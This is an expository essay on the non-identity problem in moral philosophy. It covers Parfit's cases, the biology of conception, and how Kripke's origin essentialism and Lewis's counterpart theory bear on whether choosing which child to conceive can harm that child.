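# The non-identity problem and counterpart relations for future people

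## How present choices decide who will exist, and why this is a problem

The non-identity problem in moral philosophy concerns choices that affect both how well future people live and which people will exist. Some of these choices give a person a life that is poor in some respect but still worth living, and that person would never have existed otherwise. Most people who think about such choices judge at least some of them wrong. It is hard to say why, because an act is usually considered wrong for leaving somebody worse off, and these choices do not seem to do that. The British philosopher Derek Parfit named the problem and gave the best-known statement of it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), though other philosophers had discovered it in the decade before.

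The non-identity problem bears on a couple's decision about when to have a child, climate and resource policy, some medical lawsuits and claims for reparations. One family of philosophers' many answers draws on metaphysics from the late 1960s onward. It gives each future person a counterpart, an individual who stands in for her in the other possible future, and compares how the two fare. The problem starts with some facts about reproduction.

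### Eggs, sperm and timing

Every human being grows from one egg and one sperm, and the odds against any particular pairing are enormous. Hundreds of millions of sperm enter the woman's body during intercourse. *Sperm selection in natural conception* (Sakkas, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2015), a review of the medical literature, cites a 1992 study that recovered a thousand or fewer from the Fallopian tubes, where fertilisation takes place. The evidence in humans is thin, but it suggests that only tens to hundreds of sperm are near the egg around ovulation, when the ovary releases it. The acidity of the vagina, the mucus of the cervix, immune cells and the narrow passage from uterus to tube stop the others. The mucus filters out poor swimmers early, but Sakkas and colleagues stress that nobody knows whether the sperm that arrive are better at fertilising an egg than the other good swimmers.

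Each sperm carries a different selection of the father's genes. Eggs and sperm form through meiosis, a kind of cell division that halves the number of chromosomes. Most human cells have 23 pairs of chromosomes, and an egg or sperm gets one from each pair at random. That alone allows 2²³ combinations, or about 8 million, according to *Genetics, Meiosis*, an entry in the medical reference work StatPearls. A couple therefore has about 70 trillion possible combinations (2²³ × 2²³), even before counting crossing over, in which the two chromosomes of a pair swap segments before they separate. *Haplotype-resolved assembly of a pig genome using single-sperm sequencing* gives a figure of about 26 observed swaps per human sperm. Since the swaps can occur in a great many places, two sperm from the same man will practically never match.

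Sperm and eggs also die quickly. Sperm last 1.4 days on average and eggs 0.7 days, according to estimates in *Quantification of urinary total luteinizing hormone immunoreactivity may improve the prediction of ovulation time*. A sperm has a 5 per cent chance of surviving more than 4.4 days and a 1 per cent chance of surviving more than 6.8 days. In *Optimizing natural fertility*, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine therefore advises couples to treat the six days ending on the day of ovulation as the fertile window.

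If a couple puts off conceiving for a month, they will have a different child. The egg that would have gone into the first child dies within a day or so of leaving the ovary. The next month's egg carries a different selection of the mother's genes, and the sperm are different too, so the two possible children are genetically related as siblings are. A delay of an hour may keep the egg but will very probably change the sperm. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, thinks even a few seconds would almost certainly do so. To avoid controversy, Parfit claims only that you would in fact never have existed if your parents had not conceived you within a month of the time when they did. Parfit also quotes a woman who liked to wonder who she and the rest of us would have been if our parents had chosen different spouses, and answers that we would have been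 no one.

### From one couple to a whole population

A public policy affects many couples at once. Suppose a government taxes fuel heavily. People travel at different times, move house, change jobs, and go to bed earlier or later. Couples who would have conceived on a Tuesday conceive on the Friday, and some people who would have married never meet. The resulting children grow up to take school places and jobs that would have gone to others, and to marry people who would have married someone else, so the change reaches families the tax itself hardly affected.

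Parfit writes that the share of people who owe their existence to the policy would grow like ripples in a pool. He thinks it plausible that after one or two centuries, the community would contain nobody who would have been born whichever policy was chosen. He asks how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

That estimate is not based on empirical research. Guy Kahane, a philosopher who has written on reproductive ethics, said in a talk on climate change that as far as he knew nobody had seriously studied how quickly different policies change who exists. The speed matters because policies begin to change who exists almost at once. Neglecting the climate will hurt people thirty years from now, many of whom would not have existed under a stricter policy. Kahane also expects some policies to have this effect sooner than others.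 If people all over the world ate much less meat, this would almost immediately affect who comes to exist, whereas geo-engineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate by technical means, might take longer to affect daily life.

In *Persons in Prospect*, Velleman supposes that a momentous policy could leave the identities of most future people unchanged. He suggests that whether governments stockpile nuclear weapons or ban them may affect the lives of only a few thousand people unless a weapon is fired, so most victims of a nuclear war in 2150 would also have been born under a ban imposed in 2015. The example is doubtful, because a few thousand altered lives in 2015 mean several thousand different children within a generation, and those children and their descendants have more than a century to meet, marry and affect who else is born. But Velleman needs only the possibility of such a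 case, and it is a fair reminder that policies differ in how much they change who will exist.

### A couple, two possible children and four claims

Suppose a couple want a child, but the woman has a condition that will leave any child she conceives now with a lasting impairment. A month of treatment would cure her condition. If they conceive now, they will have a daughter, Ann, whose life will be harder than most but well worth living. If they wait a month, they will have a different daughter, Beth, with no impairment. A welfare level is a number for how good a whole life is for the person living it, with zero dividing lives worth living from lives not worth living. Ann's welfare would be 5 and Beth's 10. Everyone else, including the parents, will fare equally well either way. The couple know all this and conceive now.

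The story has several versions. Lawlor discusses one from Joel Feinberg, in which a couple knowingly conceive a child with a serious and permanent impairment, although waiting a month would have given them a healthy one. In Kahane's version, a rubella epidemic will pass in a few months, and a child conceived before then will be born blind and deaf.

Four claims about Ann's parents all seem true:

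1. It was wrong of them to conceive now.
2. It was wrong only if it was bad for Ann.
3. It was bad for Ann only if she would have existed had they waited.
4. Ann would not have existed had they waited.

The four claims cannot all be true. Claims 3 and 4 imply that conceiving now was not bad for Ann. Together with claim 2, this implies that conceiving now was not wrong, which contradicts claim 1. Anyone who wants a consistent view has to give up at least one of the claims and explain why it looked true.

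Claim 1 needs little argument. Waiting a month would have been no great burden, and because the couple didn't wait, they have a child with half the welfare that their child could have had.

Claim 2 rests on the person-affecting principle, which says that a choice is wrong, or an outcome worse, only if it is bad for someone. (An outcome, or possible world, is a complete way things could turn out, including who exists and how well they live.) Parfit's short version is "what is bad must be bad for someone". *The Nonidentity Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credits Jan Narveson with a statement of how the principle limits utilitarianism: we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. In the example, Ann is the only person for whom the choice could be bad. The parents lose nothing by it, and it is hard to see how they could have harmed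 Beth, who never exists.

Claim 3 comes from the comparative account of harm, on which an act is bad for someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Suppose Ann would otherwise not have existed. Some philosophers hold that a person has no welfare level in an outcome where she does not exist, so there is nothing to compare Ann's 5 with, and it cannot be worse for her. Others set the welfare level of non-existence at zero, so Ann, at 5, is better off. Parfit considers both positions and concludes that the choice is not worse for the child on either. This reasoning assumes that Ann's life is worth living. If her welfare were −5, the second group could say that never existing would have been better for her, and claim 3 would fail.

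An act can harm someone who does not yet exist. Parfit imagines leaving broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, where a hundred years later it wounds a child. If he had buried the glass safely, the same child would have walked through the wood unhurt. He has therefore made her worse off than she would otherwise have been, even though she was born long after the act. The trouble in Ann's case is that there is no outcome in which she exists and is better off, not that she did not yet exist when her parents chose.

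### "Would not have existed" and "could not have existed"

Claim 4 is about what would have happened if Ann's parents had waited. It is easy to mistake for the stronger claim that Ann could not have existed if they had waited, and the difference will be important.

If a clinic had frozen the egg and sperm from which Ann grew and combined them a month later, Ann would presumably have been conceived after the treatment. This is logically and physically possible, but it would not have happened, because the couple had no such clinic or plan. A shorter delay leaves more room for Ann to exist. If the couple had conceived a minute later, the same sperm might still have reached the egg first, though the odds against it were many millions to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes standard cases in which the person very probably would not have existed otherwise from those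 in which she practically could not have, because years go by and the egg is lost. Melinda Roberts bases a reply on the first kind of case, arguing that before the parents act, the chance of having this particular child is tiny whatever they do.

Parfit asserts only the weaker claim. Philosophers disagree about which properties are essential to a person, meaning that she could not have existed without them. One well-known view, origin essentialism, holds that a person could not have come from a different sperm and egg. Parfit does not rely on it. He thinks people who disagree about what could have happened can agree about what would in fact have happened, and that every plausible view supports claim 4.

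That last step is less secure than the biology behind it. The biology establishes that if the couple wait, the egg and sperm that would have produced Ann never meet, and a different egg and a different sperm do. Claim 4 also requires that the child who grows from the other pair is not Ann. Biology can't settle that, because it depends on what it takes for someone in another possible outcome to count as Ann. Velleman calls it "fairly uncontroversial" that two different pairs of gametes (eggs and sperm) would produce two different persons, and most people would agree. But it is a premise about persons, and someone who rejected it could accept all the biology and still deny that Ann would never have existed.

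### How philosophers found the problem, 1972 to 1984

Heyd (2009), in *The Intractability of the Nonidentity Problem*, finds it surprising in retrospect that philosophers did not address the problem until the 1970s. In his view, they took for granted the identity of the people whom a moral judgement concerns, and had to confront the problem only when birth control, population planning and genetic screening gave people some control over who would be born.

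An early version of the argument came from theology. In "Must God Create the Best?" (1972), Robert Adams defended God by arguing that he would wrong nobody by creating a world less good than the best possible one, since the creatures in the lesser world would not have existed in the better. Thomas Schwartz applied the same reasoning to public policy in "Obligations to Posterity" (1978). He argued that we do not owe it to our distant descendants to make sacrifices for their lasting benefit, because the sacrifices would bring different descendants into existence and leave none of them better off. Gregory Kavka's "The Futurity Problem" (1978), in the same volume, also addressed what we owe to people who do not yet exist. Parfit had been publishing on the subject since 1976, and Heyd credits him as the first to take up the challenge and show how deep it went. Schwartz had accepted the conclusion,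 but Parfit thought that a principle with such consequences had to be false.

In *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), Kavka called the underlying fact the "precariousness" of existence and devised two cases. In the first, a pill taken just before sex slightly heightens the pleasure and leaves any child conceived with a mild disability. Pausing to take the pill changes which sperm reaches the egg, so the disabled child would not have existed without the pill. In the second, a couple sign a binding contract with a wealthy man to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to be his slave, in return for $50,000. The child's life as a slave is still worth living, and without the contract the couple would have had a different child or none.

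Kavka calls what the couple do outrageous, and hardly anyone will disagree. But the slave child case is a weaker test of the person-affecting principle than it seems. Selling one's child into slavery is objectionable for reasons besides the child's low welfare, such as the exploitation and the contempt for what a child is, and readers may be responding to those. The pill case and the case of Ann and Beth have fewer such distractions.

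Parfit gives the example of a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives him a bad start, which has bad effects throughout his life, though his life is worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. The natural objection to her decision is that having a child now will be worse for the child. Parfit replies that this is false of the particular boy she has, and he sets aside the suggestion that "her child" might mean whichever child she ends up having. He still believes it would have been better if she had waited.

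To capture this belief, Parfit proposes the Same Number Quality Claim: if two possible outcomes would contain the same number of people, the one whose people have the lower quality of life is worse. An awkward consequence is that if it is better beforehand that the girl wait, it is still true thirty years later that it would have been better if she had waited, and so better if her actual son had not been her child. Parfit accepts this, and thinks he could do so even if he were the son, because it does not mean that his existence is bad or that a mother who loves him ought to regret having had him.

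The most far-reaching case is Depletion, in which a community chooses between using up certain resources and conserving them. Compared with Conservation, Depletion makes life slightly better for the next two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. But none of the people alive by then would have existed under Conservation, and their lives are worth living. So although Depletion lowers the quality of life for millions of people, it is worse for none of them. Parfit considers this decisive against the person-affecting principle, because he thinks such a large fall in the quality of life must provide some moral reason against Depletion.

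The same problem arises outside philosophy. In a suit for wrongful life, a disabled child, or someone acting for her, claims damages because doctors failed to warn her parents of a genetic risk or to carry out the right test. No treatment could have cured her, and with proper advice her parents would have had a different child instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most courts have felt bound to reject such claims, because under negligence law they must decide whether the defendant left the claimant worse off. Claims for reparations face the same obstacle when the claimants' parents would never have met without the injustice. A common argument in climate politics is that people in rich countries owe a debt because they have benefited from the industrial revolution. Kahane points out that the same problem casts doubt on this argument, since these people would not exist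 if the industrial revolution had not happened.

### Whether non-identity makes a moral difference

Parfit thinks the objection to Depletion is just as strong as the objection to a policy that did the same damage to people who would have existed anyway. He calls this the No-Difference View. Someone might instead think that Depletion is wrong, but less wrong than the other policy. Parfit tests his view with a choice between two medical programmes.

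Two rare conditions, J and K, cause the same disability in children. The disability is not trivial, but lives with it are clearly worth living. A woman who has Condition J while pregnant can take a simple treatment that protects the child she is carrying. Condition K has no treatment but always disappears within two months, so a woman who has it can avoid having a child with the disability only by putting off conception. There is money for only one of two programmes. Pregnancy Testing would find and treat women with Condition J, and each year 1,000 children who would have been disabled would be born without the disability. Preconception Testing would find women with Condition K and advise them to wait, and each year 1,000 children without the disability would be born in place of 1,000 different children with it.

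If the planners cancel Pregnancy Testing, their decision is worse for everyone the programme would have cured each year. If they cancel Preconception Testing, there will be just as many disabled people, but the decision is worse for none of them, because with the programme their parents would have had other children instead. Parfit assumes that those who could have been cured never learn this, so that resentment does not add to their burden. He judges the two programmes equally worthwhile, and would prefer Preconception Testing if it got results in a few more cases.

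He also argues that, given that some people will have the disability, it would be no worse if, unknown to them, a cure had been possible. That fact would not make them worse off than people whose disability was incurable, nor would it give them a stronger claim to be cured. Choosing their programme would only make them luckier than the others.

This argument will not persuade a convinced defender of the person-affecting principle. It is based on how well off the people in an outcome are, but such a defender thinks it also matters how much those people have lost compared with what they would have had, and only the first group have lost anything. The argument therefore depends on the judgement about the programmes, and Parfit's only support for that judgement is his report that he knows some people who reject it and more who share it. Still, the example raises the standard for a solution. Anyone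 who shares Parfit's judgement will not be satisfied with a faint reason for the couple to have Beth instead of Ann, and will want one as strong as it would have been if the treatment had raised Ann's own welfare from 5 to 10.

### Which claim to give up

The best-known replies that do without counterparts differ in which of the four claims they reject.

David Heyd and David Boonin reject claim 1 and hold that Ann's parents did nothing wrong. Heyd argues that decisions about whom to create fall outside moral judgements about harm and benefit. Boonin limits the conclusion to lives worth living. He explains our contrary reaction as a habit, because in ordinary life a person who is badly off has usually been made worse off by something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that philosophers who have clearly distinguished being badly off from being made worse off since Parfit still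 think Depletion is wrong.

Believers in impersonal value reject claim 2. They think an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, and that the couple did wrong because a life at 10 is better than a life at 5, whoever lives it. Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, is the simplest such view. It implies what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The Same Number Quality Claim avoids that result but can't guide governments on environmental policy because, as Kahane observes, environmental policies always change how many people will exist as well as who they are.

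Those who appeal to rights also reject claim 2, because they think an act can wrong someone without being bad for her. In James Woodward's example, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline has still wronged him. Parfit doubts that this helps with future people. He recalls a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician had welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had been 14 and his early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. If he had a right to a better start, he could waive it. Rights also cannot explain the objection to a milder form of Depletion that leaves later generations better off than we are, but worse off than others would have been under Conservation.

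Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman reject both claim 3 and the comparative account of harm. Harman holds that causing a person pain, disease or disability harms her, even if she would otherwise not have existed. It is hard to say which conditions are harms and how much they count against a life that is good overall. For example, a surgeon who opens a patient's chest to save her life also causes her pain and injury.

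Parfit's last proposal, in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (2017), gives up claim 2 but keeps part of the idea behind it. He counts being brought into a life worth living as a benefit, even though never existing would not have been worse for the person. Under his Wide Dual Principle, one outcome is better than another in one way if it benefits people more in total, and in another way if it benefits each person more. Existing gives Ann a benefit of 5 and would have given Beth a benefit of 10, so the couple chose the smaller benefit, although their choice was worse for nobody.

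Defenders of counterpart replies challenge claim 4, or the way claims 3 and 4 fit together. They accept that if the couple had delayed, a different egg and sperm would have joined. But they hold that Beth may still be the right person to consider when we ask how Ann would have fared.

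## Kripke and Lewis on how a person could have been different (1968 to 1986)

If Ann's parents wait to conceive, a different egg and sperm will join, but this biological fact doesn't settle whether the resulting child is Ann. Saul Kripke (1972) makes a similar point about nations in *Naming and Necessity*. If we describe an imagined history entirely in terms of people, we can still ask whether one of its nations is England.

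The question about Ann concerns her essential properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Essential vs. Accidental Properties* contrasts these with accidental properties, which a thing has but could have lacked. Being five feet tall is accidental to a woman who would have grown taller on a better diet, while being human is probably essential to her. If coming from one particular egg and sperm is essential too, Beth cannot be Ann. Kripke thought this origin was essential, while the American philosopher David Lewis thought the answer depended on what people had in mind when they asked.

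### The Queen's parents

Kripke's book comes from lectures he gave in January 1970. In them he says that we can simply suppose that Richard Nixon himself lost the 1968 election, and ask what would have followed. We don't need a test that picks Nixon out by his qualities, because we have already supposed that the loser is Nixon. Kripke rejects the picture of a possible world as a distant country that we watch through a telescope, looking for the inhabitant who most resembles Nixon.

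A supposition about a person still has to describe something possible, and Kripke thinks some don't. His main example is Queen Elizabeth II. He asks whether she could have come from Mr and Mrs Truman, given that she actually came from the king and queen. A newspaper could announce, without contradicting itself, that she was really the Trumans' daughter, but that would be a discovery about who her parents actually were, not about who they could have been. The Trumans might have had a daughter who closely resembled Elizabeth and even became Queen of England, but in Kripke's view that daughter would have been a different woman.

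To support this, he imagines the history of the world running as it did up to some moment and then diverging. If it had diverged after the Queen's birth, she could have become a pauper. The divergence can even come before a person exists. Kripke says that he himself might have been deformed if something had damaged the fertilised egg from which he grew. He finds it much harder to imagine a course of events in which the Queen has different parents. He takes a similar view of the origin of a wooden table in the lecture room. A carpenter could have built a table just like it from another block of wood, or from ice out of the Thames, and put it in the same place, but it would have been a different table.

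In Ann's case the two histories diverge before conception, when her parents decide whether to wait. In both, the couple has a first child. It will seem obvious that these are different children only to someone who already uses the fertilised egg to identify a child across the two histories. Kripke admits that reflecting on his examples convinced him but may not convince others.

Many people are sure that they would never have existed if their parents had not met, but this supports origin essentialism less than it may seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Essential vs. Accidental Properties* give the example of a house that would never have burned down if Ed had not lit a cigarette, though it could still have burned down in some other way. Such convictions may also have a psychological source. The paper *Essentialism* considers whether people have these convictions because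 things really have essences or because people tend to think of things as having them.

### An argument from two sisters

In a footnote, Kripke sketches what he calls "something like proof" of the necessity of origins. He uses two tables and two blocks of wood, but the argument is easy to restate for the couple. Pair A is the egg and sperm that produce Ann, and pair B is the egg and sperm that produce Beth.

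1. A clinic could have used both pairs. So there is a possible world in which Ann grows from pair A and Beth grows from pair B.
2. In that world Ann and Beth are two different people.
3. If two people are different, they are different in every possible world.
4. So in a world where only Beth exists, she is not Ann.

Kripke also requires that using one pair not affect whether the other can be used, and a clinic could meet this requirement.

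The argument shows, at most, that Beth could not have been Ann. Origin essentialism implies something stronger, that nobody who grew from pair B could have been Ann, and to reach that conclusion we have to assume that pair B would always produce the same person. Without this assumption, pair B might produce Beth at the clinic but Ann when the couple wait. Nathan Salmon's version of the argument (1981) includes such an assumption, and Teresa Robertson offered two counterexamples to it in 1998. John Hawthorne and Tamar Gendler revised the assumption in 2000 to avoid one of them, and Robertson replied that the other still applied.

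Part of the difficulty is that a thing could apparently have had a slightly different origin. A carpenter could have cut the block for a table a millimetre further along the trunk and still made the same table. Two tables might come from blocks so different that neither table could have come from the other's block, yet a third block, halfway between those two, could have become either table. So knowing which block a table came from is not always enough to identify the table.

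For people, identical twins are a more direct counterexample, because they are two people who grow from one egg and one sperm. If the embryo from pair B had split, two girls would have grown from it, and they could not both have been Beth.

Even if origin essentialism is true, it gives only a necessary condition for being Ann. If a clinic had frozen pair A and combined it a month later, the principle would be consistent with the resulting child being Ann but would not imply it. If that embryo had split, the principle would not determine which twin was Ann, or whether either was. Kripke's wording also does not clearly cover Kavka's pill case. Kripke asks how somebody from "a totally different sperm and egg" could be the Queen, but Kavka's couple pause only for a moment, so the egg is probably the same and only the sperm differs. Finally, the principle might be true of Ann but not of everything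 that shares her body, a possibility on which Shamik Dasgupta later built a reply to the non-identity problem.

For the couple's choice, though, origin essentialism clearly implies that if they wait, nobody in that outcome is Ann, because nobody grows from pair A. Parfit thought claim 4 didn't need support from origin essentialism, because every plausible view of persons would agree with it. But Lewis had already published a view on which claim 4 is true in some conversations and false in others.

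### Counterparts

Lewis (1968), in *Counterpart Theory and Quantified Modal Logic*, starts from the postulate that nothing is in more than one possible world. You are in the actual world only. Other worlds contain your counterparts, who "resemble you closely in content and context in important respects", and who resemble you more closely than anything else in their worlds does. They are not you, but they are the people you would have been if things had gone differently. Lewis uses them to explain what it means to say that a person could have been different:

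- She could have been F if at least one of her counterparts, in some world, is F.
- She is essentially F if all her counterparts are F.

For example, Ann could have been a dentist if one of her counterparts is a dentist. She is essentially human if every one of her counterparts is human. In symbols, let *a* be the person, and let W*w* mean that *w* is a world, I*xw* that *x* is in *w*, and C*xa* that *x* is a counterpart of *a*. Then "*a* could have been F" becomes

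∃w∃x (Ww & Ixw & Cxa & Fx)

and "*a* is essentially F" becomes

∀w∀x ((Ww & Ixw & Cxa) → Fx).

These rules consider only worlds in which a person has a counterpart, and in every such world the counterpart exists. They therefore have the awkward consequence that "everything actual necessarily exists" is true, even if some actual people lack counterparts in some worlds. Lewis noticed this and considered a revision that David Kaplan had brought to his attention, but rejected it because it allowed a thing not to be identical with itself. For claim 4, it is simplest to talk about counterparts directly. Saying that Ann does not exist in an outcome means that nobody in that outcome is her counterpart.

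Lewis became famous for believing that other possible worlds are as real as ours, with flesh-and-blood people in them, but counterpart theory does not require this. In *Beyond the Humphrey Objection*, Sider (2006) defends a version in which possible worlds and the people in them are sets of sentences, rather like stories. On this version, Beth can be Ann's counterpart even if no real Beth exists anywhere.

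### Why similarity works differently from identity

Identity is symmetric, so if Kate is identical with Mary, then Mary is identical with Kate. It is also transitive, so if Kate is identical with Mary and Mary is identical with Nora, then Kate is identical with Nora. The counterpart relation is based on similarity and need not be symmetric or transitive.

Suppose a single score captures everything relevant about a person. Someone's counterpart in another world is whoever has the closest score there, as long as the two scores are no more than 4 apart.

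| World | People and their scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | Kate 0, Liz 4 |
| 2 | Mary 3 |
| 3 | Nora 6 |

Mary is Kate's counterpart, because Mary is the only person in world 2 and is 3 points from Kate. But Kate is not Mary's counterpart, because Liz is closer to Mary than Kate is. So the relation is not symmetric. Nora is Mary's counterpart, since they are also 3 points apart, but Nora is 6 points from Kate, which is too far. So the relation is not transitive. If Mary had a twin with the same score, Kate would have two counterparts in world 2. Lewis illustrates the lack of symmetry with someone who is a blend of you and your brother. He resembles you more than anyone else in his world does, but he resembles your brother even more, so he is your counterpart and you are not his.

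The counterpart relation is not transitive, which helps with a puzzle about origins. If a table could have come from slightly different wood, it seems it could also have come from wood slightly different from that. After enough steps, it could have come from a completely different block, which Kripke and many others deny. This is the Chisholm-Chandler paradox, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* mentions the way counterpart theory handles it as a possible advantage of the theory. Each table in the series can be a counterpart of the one before it, although the last is not a counterpart of the first.

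In the example, Mary is also Liz's counterpart, so two different people in one world can share a counterpart in another. This conflicts with the third step of Kripke's argument about origins. Lewis explicitly rejects the principle that different things must be different in every world. Someone who accepts his theory can agree that Ann and Beth would be sisters if a clinic had produced them both, and still hold that Beth is a counterpart of Ann in the outcome where the couple wait and have only Beth. Kripke's argument from two sisters therefore cannot refute a counterpart reply to the non-identity problem without a separate argument against counterpart theory.

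Kripke objected on formal grounds that counterpart theory breaks the familiar law of logic that what is true of everything is true of each particular thing. Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, answered that the laws of logic still hold. In his view, the usual notation for possibility and necessity is an abbreviation, and the apparent exceptions disappear once we write that notation out in terms of counterparts.

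### Which similarities count

Any two people are alike in some ways and unlike in others, so whether one is a counterpart of the other depends on which similarities matter. In 1983 Lewis listed four things that the idea of a counterpart leaves open: which similarities count, how much weight each has, how similar somebody must be, and whether a good enough candidate is ruled out when somebody else is more similar. People settle these differently in different conversations. The resulting relations range from one on which anything is a counterpart of anything, so that things have no essences worth mentioning, to one on which a thing's only counterpart is itself, so that all its properties are essential to it.

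Lewis thinks counterpart relations often give decisive weight to origins, especially when philosophers discuss essences. We need such a relation to make sense of the thought that Hitler could have led a blameless life while somebody else rose to power and did what Hitler did. If similarity of career decided the matter, the wicked man in that story would be Hitler's counterpart, and we would have to say that Hitler was wicked in it. But Lewis treats match of origins as one kind of similarity among others, with special weight only in conversations where it is needed.

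In *On the Plurality of Worlds*, Lewis (1986) uses a rule of accommodation to explain how conversation affects which similarities matter. Under this rule, what people say tends to become true because saying it makes certain features relevant. A cyclist can truly call a road flat because the description makes small bumps irrelevant. If a surveyor then mentions the bumps, the same road may no longer count as flat. Lewis thinks that claims about what a person could have been work in much the same way. He suggests that someone asked whether they could have had different parents could reasonably give the first answer that comes to mind and defend it firmly. The answer would bring in a counterpart relation that made it true, if any suitable relation could. So when a philosopher insists that nobody could have had a different origin, Lewis counts the claim as true, but only in the context created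 by that insistence.

The rule still limits what people can correctly say. A conversation can change only which facts about other possible people count when we say what would have happened to Ann. It can't change which sperm reached the egg or how well her life goes, just as describing a road differently can't change its length or flatten a mountain pass.

### Two ways of pairing Ann

If the couple wait, Beth is the only candidate to be Ann's counterpart. Ann and Beth have the same parents, are as closely related genetically as siblings, and would be born about a month apart into the same home, but they come from different eggs and sperm. Whether Beth qualifies depends on which similarities and differences we count.

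| What has most weight | Ann's counterpart if the couple wait | "Ann would not have existed" | Ann's loss in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coming from the same egg and sperm | Nobody | True | None |
| Being the couple's first child | Beth | False | 5 |

When origins have the most weight, claim 4 is true and Parfit's reasoning holds. When being the couple's first child has the most weight, Ann would have existed with a welfare level of 10 instead of 5 if they had waited, so conceiving now was bad for her even on the comparative account of harm. The choice can then be wrong under the person-affecting principle, and the other three claims can all be true.

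Being somebody's first child can legitimately count as a point of similarity. It is a fact about a person's family rather than her body, but Lewis mentioned similarity of context as well as of content in 1968. Ordinary talk also seems to favour counting it at times. A friend who urges the mother to wait might say, "Your first child will have an easier start", and then describe what the child would gain. A lecturer who has just explained how many sperm compete for the egg is likely to leave the audience thinking that a different child would have been born. On Lewis's view the friend and the lecturer can both be right, because they have different similarities in mind.

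This may explain why the four claims looked true together. We read the first two while thinking about a child with a poor start in life, and the fourth while thinking about biology. Each may be true in the setting where we consider it, although there is no single setting in which all four are true. But this does not yet settle whether the couple should wait, because they have to make one choice, whichever setting we discuss it in.

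Letting the answer depend on the conversation is also uncomfortable. Suppose Ann's parents are accused of having harmed her, and they reply by talking at length about eggs and sperm. If talk of origins makes origins decisive, they gain a defence merely by raising the subject, and Ann could remove it by changing the subject back to their first child. Christopher Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, wants the permissibility of such choices to have one definite answer, so he replaces this part of Lewis's view with a fixed rule for moral judgements.

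### Humphrey and the child in the wood

Hubert Humphrey lost the 1968 American presidential election to Nixon, and he presumably cared that he might have won. According to counterpart theory, "Humphrey might have won" is true because a counterpart of Humphrey wins in another possible world. Kripke objects that the claim is then no longer about Humphrey. He writes that Humphrey "could not care less whether someone else, no matter how much resembling him," was victorious in another possible world.

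Lewis replies that Humphrey himself has the property of possibly winning, because a counterpart of his wins. Lewis also considers a view that gives Kripke more of what he seems to want, on which Humphrey is a huge object spread across many worlds, whose parts are all his counterparts. Part of Humphrey would then literally win. Lewis objects that the object made up of Humphrey and Nixon also has a part that wins, which is no comfort to Humphrey. He thinks the win matters because the winner is Humphrey's counterpart, and we can say that without the huge object.

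Michael De, in *On the Humphrey Objection to Modal Realism*, thinks that this reply misses the main complaint, which is that a counterpart should have nothing to do with whether Humphrey might have won. One can make this complaint while granting that, on Lewis's theory, Humphrey himself has the property. As a test, De proposes that if having one property just is having another, a person should care about having the first if and only if she cares about having the second. Humphrey cares that he might have won but apparently doesn't care that he has a winning counterpart.

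Sider answers that people can care about a property under one description and not under another, so long as it isn't obvious that both descriptions pick out the same property. A correct analysis need not be obvious to everyone who uses the words. De accepts this but replies that someone convinced of the analysis can no longer reasonably treat the two descriptions differently. He gives the test little weight, though, and offers a reason why Humphrey might care about his winning counterpart. If you want to know whether your car can do 200 kilometres an hour, it would be odd not to care whether another car of exactly the same model can. Likewise, Humphrey and his counterpart may have been exactly alike up to some point in the campaign, and the counterpart's victory bears on what Humphrey could have done.

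The objection becomes more pressing when counterparts are used to explain harm. If Beth is Ann's counterpart, conceiving now was worse for Ann because Beth would have had a better life. But Ann might say that she doesn't see what Beth's better life has to do with her, since she would not have lived any of it.

A counterpart theorist can reply that this proves too much. In Parfit's example, a child steps on broken glass that somebody left in a wood. On Lewis's theory, saying that she would have been unhurt if he had buried the glass means that she has an unhurt counterpart in that outcome, who is not literally her either. If harm could never depend on how a counterpart fares, the theory would imply that nobody is ever harmed. So the fact that Beth is someone else, in Lewis's strict sense, does not by itself distinguish Ann's case from ordinary harm.

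But the counterparts in the two cases differ in how much they share. The child in the wood and her unhurt counterpart come from the same egg and sperm and have lived the same life until one of them treads on the glass. Humphrey and the counterpart who wins are closely alike too. Ann and Beth share parents and a place in the family, but they were never alike in every respect, and Beth's good health does not show that anyone could have spared Ann her impairment. Lewis's rule of accommodation allows us to say, in the right conversation, that Ann would have been better off if her parents had waited. To give her the same complaint as the child in the wood, a defender of counterparts must also show that being the couple's first child is a similarity that matters for harm.

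## Treating the two possible children as counterparts (2006 to 2013)

In *Genetic Selection and Modal Harms*, Wrigley (2006) applied Lewis's theory to the non-identity problem as part of a debate about genetic screening. He argued against the defence that couples who screen for genetic conditions before conception harm no one, whatever they choose, because they are deciding which child to have. To do this, he rejected claim 4, that Ann would not have existed if her parents had waited. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only a handful of philosophers have questioned the assumptions about identity behind the problem.

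### Harm by comparison with a counterpart

Parfit claims that you would never have existed if your parents had conceived at another time. Wrigley distinguishes three things this could mean: that you had to come from the same matter, that your parents had to conceive you when they did, or that you had to have the same genes. He thinks the non-identity argument depends on Kripke's view that a person's origin is essential to her. He rejects that view but keeps the person-affecting principle.

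He then uses counterparts to define a modal harm, where "modal" means concerning possibility and necessity. Ann can claim such a harm if she has a condition that is bad for her, her parents had a practicable alternative, and her counterpart in that alternative lacks the condition. Her parents can still dispute whether the condition is bad for her or whether the alternative was practicable.

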